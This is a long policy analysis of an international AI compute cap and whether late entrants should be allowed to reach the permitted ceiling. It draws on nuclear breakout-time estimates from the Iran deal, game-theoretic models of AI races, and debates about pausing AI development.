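Counting chips works as a control because training takes so many of them. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can ignore who runs ceiling-level models unless one is dangerous, in which case they have to control its use as well. A group running it on a few chips would be below the 16-chip limit at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

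Barnett also assesses how easily governments could recover from different setbacks. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them. Losing track of existing chips would be difficult to reverse, and Barnett says that their widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". Training a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo, even if its developer deleted the weights. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies and intermediate versions on different machines, so even an honest developer that deleted them all would have no way to prove it.

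Each developer that trains a dangerous model adds a set of weights that inspectors must account for indefinitely, so thirty such developers would leave them with six times as many sets as five would. The total would not fall when a developer closed down or switched to other work. If governments limited the number of developers only after catch-up, all the existing models would remain.

Governments would have to monitor ordinary use instead. According to Barnett, they could look for prohibited activities, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Looking for prohibited activities means screening customers' requests. If a million customers each sent ten requests a day and a filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would face 1,000 false alarms daily. Spreading the same customers over thirty developers instead of five would not change that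 number, but all thirty would have to run a good filter and report honestly. Reading people's requests also intrudes on their privacy much more than auditing a company's training run does.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty methods for governing the use of AI models and judged that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and controls at a cloud provider do little about open weights. These methods could therefore work fairly well for a late entrant that sells access through a supervised data centre, but poorly for a military project or a developer that publishes its weights.

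Scher and Thiergart think a promising approach is to secure the weights so well that they never leave a data centre, and to monitor that data centre closely. One developer with poor security could defeat this. Barnett concludes that it would be far less costly not to train dangerous models at all. Under a compute cap, that means setting the cap low enough that catch-up is harmless.

### Declared developers and hidden projects

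Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as more actors become able to break an agreement. The extra cost looks manageable for declared developers whose permitted models are harmless, because they submit registers, accept inspectors and mostly use chips that would need monitoring anyway. Untracked chips are probably the greater danger. If 1% of the roughly one million untracked chips ended up in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, and inspectors might never know where to look.

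Allowing catch-up could reduce the number of hidden projects. A government barred from training at the ceiling can get such a model only by building it in secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of 25 excluded states would start secret projects, but only one would if all 25 could reach the ceiling legally. Inspectors would then have 24 more declared developers to check and four fewer secret projects to find. That would probably be worthwhile, because inspectors are much better at checking known data centres than at finding unknown ones. But nobody knows how many governments would behave this way.

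A declared project could also make a secret one easier, since it trains engineers and gives a government a legitimate reason to buy chips. Inspectors would have to account for those chips and keep interviewing the engineers, but if a state hid its whole programme, they would have no purchase records to check and no staff to interview.

The timing of the offer may also matter. Barnett expects that governments that foresee a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect. A credible promise that late entrants could still reach the ceiling would weaken that motive, but only if governments heard it before they started buying. Chips already in secret military sites would be much harder to bring under inspection. Even an honest government might refuse to admit foreign inspectors, and its rivals could not tell whether it was protecting ordinary military secrets or a prohibited training run.

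## Breakout from the ceiling and the comparison with nuclear latency

A state that reaches the ceiling legally could break the agreement without a hidden project, by expelling the inspectors and starting a larger training run on chips it has already declared. Its breakout time is how long it would need to build a prohibited system after deciding to. A state that could build such a system but has not is said to have latency, so catch-up increases the number of latent states. Both ideas come from nuclear arms control, where governments have spent decades dealing with countries that could build a bomb but have not.

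### How the Iran deal was meant to provide a year's warning

For a nuclear programme, breakout time usually means the time it takes to produce enough material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) uses the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard for that amount, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope U-235, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Analysts at the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, estimate that one bomb requires about 5,000 SWU.

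The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. The Washington Institute reports that US officials estimated that each could produce 0.9 to 1.0 separative work units (SWU) a year. Dividing 5,000 SWU by the centrifuges' combined yearly output gives a breakout time of 12 to 13 months. Iran's figure of 0.66 SWU per centrifuge would give about 18 months.

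The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had to limit enriched uranium as well as centrifuges, because partly enriched uranium needs less further work to reach weapons grade. Before the deal, Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges. The Washington Institute estimated that they would have needed six to seven months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from natural uranium, but only three months from Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the effort of reaching weapons grade, and in 2013 Iran had about 200 kilograms enriched to 20%. It diluted or converted this material under an interim agreement. The 2015 deal then capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms enriched to no more than 3.67%, far too little for a bomb.

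Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that US negotiators were instructed to secure a breakout time of one year and keep it there for at least a decade. They could have allowed more uranium and fewer centrifuges, or the reverse, and kept the same breakout time. The agreement, reproduced in USIP's *The Final Deal*, also restricted some enrichment research for eight years. Better centrifuges shorten breakout time, as better algorithms would for AI. The one-year target was meant to leave time for a response. JINSA (2022), a pro-Israel think tank in Washington, argued that anything under two months could be too short for the United States and its partners to detect a dash for a bomb and stop it.

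Breakout time measures a country's capability rather than its intentions. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits, and by June 2020 the estimates had fallen to three to six months. The Arms Control Association points out that the US State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon. The estimates also assume that a country uses its known plants, but US intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb at secret sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*.

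Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and in November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but not opened to it (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening more attacks (Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). The bombing destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment capacity, but outsiders now know much less about what remains, so new estimates of its breakout time involve far more guesswork.

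### Does latency deter rivals or provoke them?

In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had no bomb, but it had a small plant for extracting plutonium, which is used in bombs. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, uses this episode to introduce deterrence without nuclear weapons. A state that is able to build a bomb can threaten to arm itself, threaten to build a bomb and use it, or leave others wondering whether it already has one.

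Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that gained the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, of which only ten built them. The two researchers also found preliminary evidence that other states were less likely to target states with this latent capacity in military disputes. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded instead that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

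Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, tried to resolve the dispute by separating countries that were racing for a bomb from those that were keeping their options open. He measured how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. When one rival gained the ability to make bomb material but held back from building a weapon, the pair's votes became 8% to 12% more similar for at least six years. When that rival was racing for a bomb, their votes became 10% to 32% less similar. Countries that held back also had fewer international crises and could deter rivals from arming, while racing led to arms races and a serious risk of preventive attack.

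UN votes measure deterrence only indirectly, and a rival reacts to what it believes about a nuclear programme, which may differ from how a researcher classifies it. Fuhrmann acknowledges this problem and relies more on his case studies than on the statistics. Even so, his distinction plausibly explains why earlier studies disagreed. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, adds that a country bargaining with the United States can have too much latency as well as too little. A country far from a bomb has little to threaten with, but others may assume that a country very close to one will build it whatever they offer.

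Restraint would be harder to demonstrate with AI than with nuclear technology. A nuclear state can avoid work that is useful only for weapons, such as preparing a test site, but a prohibited training run uses the same chips, engineers and much the same code as a permitted one. A late entrant at the ceiling could therefore appear to be racing past it even if it was content to stay there. Its rivals might also be more willing to attack, because bombing a data centre would not spread radiation. States seriously considered preventive strikes on nuclear plants in 18 cases between 1942 and 2000, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, but the danger of spreading radiation made them hesitate to bomb working sites.

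### The same calculation for AI chips

For AI, the minimum breakout time is the extra training compute needed, divided by the number of chips and the useful speed of each:

T ≥ ΔF / (N × s)

Here ΔF is the extra compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips and s is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. Suppose a system trained with 10^26 FLOP would be dangerous, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The table also shows the effect of algorithms improving threefold a year.

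| Chips | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,894 days | 965 days | 322 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |

These are minimum times because a real project also has to prepare data, run experiments and recover from failures. But a violator might be able to continue training a permitted model instead of starting from nothing. If that model had already been trained with 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 chips would finish in 260 days instead of 289. This would save about 10% of the compute, a much smaller share than the enrichment work Iran could have saved by starting with its 20% uranium.

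A late entrant gets most of its breakout capacity from the chips it buys to catch up. If the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 chips can complete the largest permitted run in 29 days. The same chips could complete the dangerous run, at 10^26 FLOP, in 289 days. If the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, a state needs only 1,000 chips to reach it in 29 days, and those chips would need almost eight years to complete the dangerous run. A low ceiling therefore keeps the permitted models weak and also gives late entrants less reason to acquire a large stock of chips, although they may want one for other purposes.

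Algorithmic progress can shorten breakout time while a violator waits. Suppose a state has enough chips to finish a prohibited run in 24 months. If it waits a year for methods that are three times as efficient, the run takes eight months and the state finishes after 20 months instead. Inspectors would see no violation during that first year. This is a strong argument for the research restrictions in MIRI's draft, even though they are hard to enforce.

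Without such restrictions, governments would have to keep removing chips to keep breakout time constant. At threefold progress a year, a state with 10,000 chips could keep only about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two.

### A pause defined by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause adapted the Iran deal's method. Governments would first decide which capabilities were gravely dangerous, then set the limit on permitted models far enough below that level that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to cross the gap. A harmless model could still be prohibited because it would bring a violator too close to the dangerous capabilities.

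The proposal counts two capabilities as dangerous: fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better successors without human help, and the ability to carry out biological attacks on people. Its author guessed that developers were then only one to two years from the first. A target of two to three years would therefore require going back to less capable models, and the proposal favours destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so developers would now have to go back further.

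Negotiators could trade the limit on models against the limit on chips, as they can with uranium and centrifuges. In the proposal's example, allowing GPT-6 with N chips per organisation might give about the same breakout time as allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 with 2N chips. The example is only a guess, but it illustrates how a country could accept older models in return for more computing power. A late entrant that wanted AI mainly for its hospitals and offices might prefer this, while an army might prefer the better model even with fewer chips.

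The target breakout time is deliberately longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. Under the proposal's reasoning, it is better to estimate three years and get one than to estimate one year and get four months. That margin for error is sensible, but the specific number has little support. Even the one-year minimum is based mostly on the observation that institutions are slow and many hold their most important meetings annually.

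The limit could also move down. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the overseeing authority might order developers to delete their best permitted models and return to the previous generation. If a violator published the weights of a model above the limit, the authority would reduce the number of chips each organisation could hold.

This is a better way to think about danger than a fixed number of operations, because it accounts for chips, algorithms and existing models together. But under such a rule, a late entrant could spend years reaching the permitted level and then have to destroy the result because of a leak in another country. It might reasonably refuse to sign, or keep a copy.

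### How AI differs from uranium

AI models can help researchers build their successors, whereas enriched uranium does not improve the centrifuges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 60% of the way to a dangerous system. The next 20 percentage points take six months, and the last 20 take three because the improved models speed up the work. Raising the permitted level from 60% to 80% would then cut breakout time from nine months to three. If progress were steady, the same change would only halve breakout time.

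Enrichment levels can mislead in a similar way, since uranium at 20% sounds far from 90% even though most of the enrichment work is done. But physicists can calculate exactly how much work remains, and nobody can do that for a model. Models that help with AI research also undermine the formula. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without a large training run. A violator could use permitted models on permitted chips to reduce ΔF, and only then start the prohibited run.

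Weights are also much easier to keep than uranium. When Iran diluted its stock of 20% enriched uranium, inspectors could measure what was left, but inspectors enforcing a compute cap could not verify that a developer had deleted every copy of a model. An authority could therefore lower the permitted level without being sure that breakout time had lengthened. Removing chips would be the most reliable adjustment, because inspectors can at least count them.

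A country that has produced enough uranium for one bomb is still some way from a usable arsenal. It has to turn the uranium gas into metal, build a device and fit it to a missile, which former US officials thought could take Iran about a year. The Arms Control Association notes that one untested bomb would also be of limited military use. Iran would therefore probably want several, and each would need more uranium. A trained AI model needs some further work before use, but its owner can then run as many copies as the available chips allow, so other governments would have little extra time to respond after the training run ended.

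Civilian demand is a problem for limits on both uranium enrichment and AI chips. The Washington Institute estimates that a batch of reactor fuel takes 120,000 separative work units (SWU) to produce, 24 times as much as the material for a bomb. A plant that could produce that batch in a year could therefore produce the material for a bomb in about 15 days. Iran accepted far fewer centrifuges than it would have needed to fuel a power station. A similar limit on AI chips would take away computing power that companies and their customers already use.

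A minimum breakout time could require owners to give up a large share of their chips. If the dangerous training run takes 10^26 FLOP, a two-year minimum allows one owner only about 4,000 chips. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, and 1% of them could finish that run in two weeks. If governments trusted the monitoring, they could let owners keep more chips, but a state that expelled the inspectors would still have the hardware.

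The biggest difference from the nuclear case is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous training run would take. Experts on Iran disagreed about the output of a centrifuge, which could change the estimated breakout time from 12 months to 18. If the dangerous run were 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^26, the estimated breakout time for AI would be a hundred times longer, and the two-year target would allow 400,000 chips instead of 4,000. Barnett warns that developers may only discover such a threshold after crossing it. Breakout times for AI are therefore useful for comparing policies, such as halving the chips or lowering the ceiling, but not yet for assuring any government that breakout would take at least two years.

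### When there are many latent states

The Iran deal restrained one country when several others already had nuclear weapons, whereas a compute cap would keep every country below the limit, including the strongest. The closest nuclear comparison is complete disarmament, and *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes a debate about it. Jonathan Schell argued in 1984 that states without bombs could still deter one another, because all of them could quickly rebuild. Kenneth Waltz replied that they would hurry to rearm "lest a newly rearmed state somehow gain an advantage". Complete disarmament has never happened, so neither argument has been tested.

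The evidence is better on whether one violation encourages others. Kaplow (2022), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, studied nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010. Members of the non-proliferation regime (the treaty and related rules against the spread of nuclear weapons) were more likely to pursue a bomb when there had been more recent violations by others. He argues that each member complies only as long as the rest do, and uses their record to judge whether they will. A compute cap would probably depend on mutual compliance too, and at first its members would have no long record to reassure them.

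Outside pressure can stop such a chain. After China tested a bomb in 1964, only India built a nuclear arsenal in response. Miller argues in *Nuclear Dominoes* that more countries reacted to the test than scholars had recognised, and that the United States did much to hold them back. In 1981, American intelligence still warned that new latent states "could initiate a process of destabilizing counter-actions" (War on the Rocks). Under a compute cap, the United States or China could put similar pressure on a smaller country. If one of them violated the cap first, the other might be the only state strong enough to respond.

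A chain of violations can be much worse when there are more latent states. Suppose each violation gives every other latent state a 5% chance of following. With five latent states in total, one violation leads to 0.2 more on average, so a chain usually ends quickly. With thirty, it leads to 1.45 more, so the chain could spread through much of the group.

But the 5% might fall as more states reach the ceiling, because a violator would gain less. Suppose a violator needs six months to build a prohibited system. An equally equipped rival at the ceiling notices after two months and starts its own run, so the violator finishes two months ahead. If the rival had still been 18 months from the ceiling, the lead would have been 20 months. A rival at the ceiling with twice as many chips would need only three months and would finish first. A government that expected this might decide not to cheat.

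One well-equipped rival is enough to shorten the lead in this way. A thirtieth latent state adds very little to that deterrent, and it might itself be the first to cheat. Most of the benefit of having near-equals therefore comes from the first few, unless later entrants are especially trustworthy or would otherwise have started secret projects.

Punishing a prohibited training run with a matching run is also dangerous. A second prohibited system might restore the balance if the main fear is that one country will dominate the others, but it would double the number of systems that could escape control. Rivals who mainly fear loss of control would do better to stop the first run by cutting off the violator's chips and trade or, in the extreme case, by force. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be willing to enforce the agreement against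 others. That seems more likely when a violation is obvious than when it is disputed.

Latent states could also violate the agreement together. If thirty states had 4,000 chips each, any one of them would need two years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Pooling all the chips would cut this to 24 days, and five states together would need less than five months. Training across several countries would be slower than these figures suggest, and partners might not trust one another with the result. Still, even if every state had a comfortably long breakout time on its own, the treaty's enforcers would have to watch for alliances as well as individual violators.

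Whether near-equals restrain a violator or join it depends largely on how much time is left once they detect the violation. If inspectors notice within two months and breakout takes a year, other governments have ten months to act together and can wait before starting runs of their own. A violator with 100,000 chips and a breakout time of 29 days would finish before anyone noticed. Each state would then have reason to start first if it merely suspected that another had begun, and there would be more grounds for suspicion among thirty states than among five.

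The incentive to break the cap also depends on how much advantage a prohibited system would bring. If the commercial or military advantage is modest, a two-month lead is hardly worth sanctions, especially when rivals are equally capable. But two months might be decisive if the system could rapidly improve itself, and recursive self-improvement is the proposal's first dangerous capability. Near-equal rivals would then do little to deter a violation, because the violator would expect to be far ahead before they finished their own systems. A chain of violations would also be most likely in this case, since governments that believed in such an advantage would be afraid to come second.

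## Racing: how the number of rivals affects caution

A developer that never breaks the cap may still neglect safety if it fears that a rival will get ahead. Most of what is known about this comes from formal models, because nobody can run an experiment that varies the number of AI developers. In these models, competition can make developers less careful, but the results differ on whether close rivals are more dangerous than distant ones, which is the more important question for catch-up.

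### A race that the least careful team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

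A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 0.5, a reckless beginner can beat a careful expert.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But if the team was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n. Setting the gain equal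 to the loss gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so the added risk that its own AI fails lowers its expected payoff by less.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that value, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety enough to catch up.

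Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, with µ = 2. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.6 and 0.4, and the stronger team wins with a 40% chance of disaster. If three teams weaker than both join the race, the leader cuts its safety to 0.24 and the chance of disaster rises to 76%, even though the newcomers could never have won. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses 0.4 with or without the weaker teams, and the chance of disaster stays at 60%. Weak late entrants therefore make this leader less careful only if it can't see how weak they are.

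The next table averages over all possible capabilities, still with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and usually makes it safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity e = 0.5 and the importance of skill µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only unskilled teams take risks here, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

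The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether teams knowing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than each knowing only its own depends on the other parameters. Shared knowledge can be safer when enmity and µ are both low.

The model has one race and one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Including accidents among the losers would make a large field look more dangerous than it does in these figures.

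### Whether close rivals are more dangerous

Catch-up under a cap would make developers more alike, which corresponds to a lower µ. If µ falls from 2 to 0.5, the risk from two bitter rivals who know only their own capabilities rises from 33% to 83%. Adding three more teams then raises it only to 92%. In this model, making two rivals nearly equal raises the risk more than adding three teams to an unequal field.

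*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant. The parameter m, called decisiveness, determines how reliably the higher score wins. Suppose m is 6 and a state cuts its safety by 0.1. If the rivals were level, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 65%. If it was 0.5 behind, its chance rises only from 5% to 8%. The same cut in safety therefore improves a state's chance of winning much more in a close race.

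More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When information is public, rivals who are far apart learn that they can relax, while close rivals learn that a little carelessness could win. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Inspections under a cap might reassure a leader early on but alarm it once several entrants had drawn level.

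Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike. But firms may instead wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments. A late entrant that could study the leaders' accidents might reasonably wait for the same reason.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion, that catching up can make a race safer. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one it understands better, or wait. In one example, deploying the most powerful version has an 11% chance of disaster, while deploying the version one level below has a 1% chance. A state that moves up a level can therefore match its old performance while cutting the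 risk of disaster from 11% to 1%.

This makes a frustrated but capable laggard the most dangerous competitor. It gambles on technology it barely understands because it hates to lose and has a fair chance of winning. If it catches up, it can be more careful. But if enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it doesn't gamble while behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues found similar results with three states.

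Their conclusion differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because, in their model, catching up also gives the laggard a better understanding of the technology, whereas in the older model it only makes the race closer. A cap might therefore calm a hostile state just behind the leaders while drawing in other states that would otherwise never have competed. The cap would help most if late entrants, as they caught up, learned to make their models safe as well as more capable.

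*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge improves steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Under pacing, the leader pauses at some point while the follower races to catch up, and once level they can wait together for safety knowledge to improve. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. In this model, catch-up is part of how the firms reach mutual restraint, even without a treaty.

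Openness also helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more can hurt the teams because they choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another. A cap that lasted for years, with regular inspections, would be more like Fudenberg and Koh's game. But that game has only two firms, so it is weak evidence about how thirty would behave.

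Experimental evidence about people who fall behind is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired 338 participants in a game where a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did, and less likely when they were ahead.

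The researchers had registered different hypotheses in advance, about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it, and the data supported neither. They found the other patterns afterwards, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The experiment makes the frustrated laggard more believable, but a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so it provides little evidence of how a company would treat a danger that everyone shared.

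### Taking away the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing: a lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize. In the model, N labs choose how much computing to spend on making AI more capable as it advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

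Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the required reduction is 0.050 for two labs, 0.083 for three and 0.106 for four. If one rule sets the same pace for every lab, the required reduction is only r, or 0.0025, however many labs there are.

| Situation in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
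|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 6% |
| Common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three labs would race at the assumed speed, so these percentages are not forecasts. The importance of the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after each lab has to count all the danger it creates closes only the last 39%. The comparison still suggests that the prize can matter much more than whether there are three rivals or five.

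A compute cap that held would remove the prize for training a prohibited system. It would also bind all developers at once, and Gan finds that a common rule achieves much more than one lab's restraint. He expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House Accord, because the accord sets no limit on speed. A compute cap isn't quite Gan's common rule, because it limits the size of a training run rather than the pace of research. His result that the number of labs doesn't matter under a common rule also assumes that the industry's total danger stays the same as labs join. If each new lab brings its own danger, the total rises even when all of them are equally careful.

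Safety improvements can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, when every lab raises the share of its computing spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also put more into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk if states then deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. Helping late entrants with safety would therefore work better alongside a limit on what they may build.

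### What developers would still compete over

Better algorithms would be the main way for developers at the cap to get ahead, so they would have reason to move researchers from safety to efficiency and to use new methods before testing them properly. The cap could add to this pressure if safety training counted towards it, because a developer that used 5% of a run's compute for safety training would have 95% left for everything else. Exempting safety training would help, but inspectors would then have to decide what qualified.

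Companies would also compete to release products. The rewards could be large even though no permitted model was transformative, and a company might skip a month of testing to win a big customer. Winning would probably be less decisive than in a race for a transformative system, because customers can switch when a better product appears. The competition might also be less dangerous, if the cap was low enough to keep permitted models fairly harmless.

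Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) shows why a cap might not persuade late entrants to stop competing. In its model, states compete for one transformative prize and many smaller advances along the way. A state that falls far enough behind gives up if the smaller advances are worth little, but if they are valuable enough, it keeps investing however far behind it is, unless the leader offers it a bargain. Ordinary AI is already valuable, so late entrants would probably keep investing even if they were certain that nobody would win the larger prize.

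Developers would not be certain that the cap would last. A developer that expects it to end has reason to prepare by buying chips, collecting data and designing a larger model. If it thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the cap will end, the chance of this happening within five years is 41%. At 1% a year, it is only 5%. Doubts about the treaty therefore restore some of the prize for winning the race, which the treaty was meant to remove. The preparations would be legal, or at least hard to distinguish from ordinary business, and each developer would see its rivals making them.

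### When the cap ends

The main argument against slowing the leaders is that it may only postpone the race and leave more competitors in it. A leader that is a year ahead when it nears a dangerous system could spend nine months on safety work and still finish first. If a cap had let five rivals catch up, the same delay would put it nine months behind all of them. Six developers would then be in a close race, with the largest prize within reach again.

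People worried about AI argued over this in a 2023 online debate about pausing development, which *Pause For Thought* summarises. One proposal, partly based on points by Zach Stein-Perlman, was a "surgical pause", in which those ahead would keep their lead until just before AI became dangerous and then use it to work on safety. If the West were two years ahead of China, for example, it could stop for slightly less than two years. Pausing too early would use up that time while researchers had only weaker models to study.

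Critics also warned of a compute overhang, meaning a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use when a pause ended. Companies could keep buying chips to run their models, and a developer whose stock doubled every nine months would have about 40 times as many after four years. When the pause ended, it could attempt a training run 40 times the size of the ceiling in the time that a permitted run used to take. Progress might then come all at once, rather than in steps with a chance to find problems at each one.

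Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, added that countries outside it would limit how long it could last. As they caught up, the pause's members would face growing pressure to lift it and might disagree about when to do so. Another participant feared that a pause might last much longer than intended and then collapse, releasing the whole overhang, unless governments enforced it with increasingly harsh international pressure.

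A durable, universal cap would avoid most of these problems. If every country with enough chips belonged to it, no outsider could take the lead or impose a deadline. If it lasted until developers knew how to build stronger systems safely, the leaders would not need a head start to make time for safety work, because everyone would already have had that time. Having many developers at the frontier would still mean more of them to inspect, but they would not all be waiting to race when the cap ended.

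The two sides differ mainly on whether the cap would last that long. Someone who expects it to collapse after three years will see catch-up as adding competitors to the most dangerous race, while someone who expects it to hold will see the lost lead as a minor drawback. No AI treaty has a record that could settle this, and the 2023 participants drew opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. Gerald Monroe pointed out that many countries had built them. David Manheim replied that arms treaties had sometimes worked and that fewer countries had built nuclear weapons than would have without cooperation.

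The leaders may have less to lose than the critics assumed. The best followers are only three to ten months behind, so a surgical pause today could not last much longer than that without the leaders losing first place. A cap that held for five years would give safety researchers far more time. It is less clear whether they could use that time well, since they would have no stronger models to study. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%, but nobody has measured such a rate.

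Governments could make the end of the cap less dangerous by raising it in steps. If it tripled each year, a 40-fold increase would take more than three years. Winning any one step would be worth less, because the next limit would soon stop the leader and let others catch up. Developers could also test each generation of models before training the next. But this works only if the treaty is still in force and inspectors remain at the data centres. If the agreement collapsed in a dispute, nobody could enforce the next limit.

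## A few leaders or many: concentration of power and balance between states

Catch-up also changes who holds power while the cap is in force. If late entrants reach the ceiling, the frontier becomes multipolar, meaning that many independent developers have models about as capable as the cap allows. If they don't, only a few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, continue to have models that capable. Arguments about which outcome is more dangerous often confuse the number of states that have a developer at the ceiling with the number of such developers in each state.

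### The case for a few leaders

A small group can agree more easily than a large one. Suppose a new safety rule works only if everyone accepts it, and each participant independently has a 95% chance of accepting. Everyone would accept 90% of the time in a group of two, 60% in a group of ten, and 46% in a group of fifteen. But a government can compel the companies on its territory, so extra firms make agreement harder mainly where governments leave firms to coordinate by themselves.

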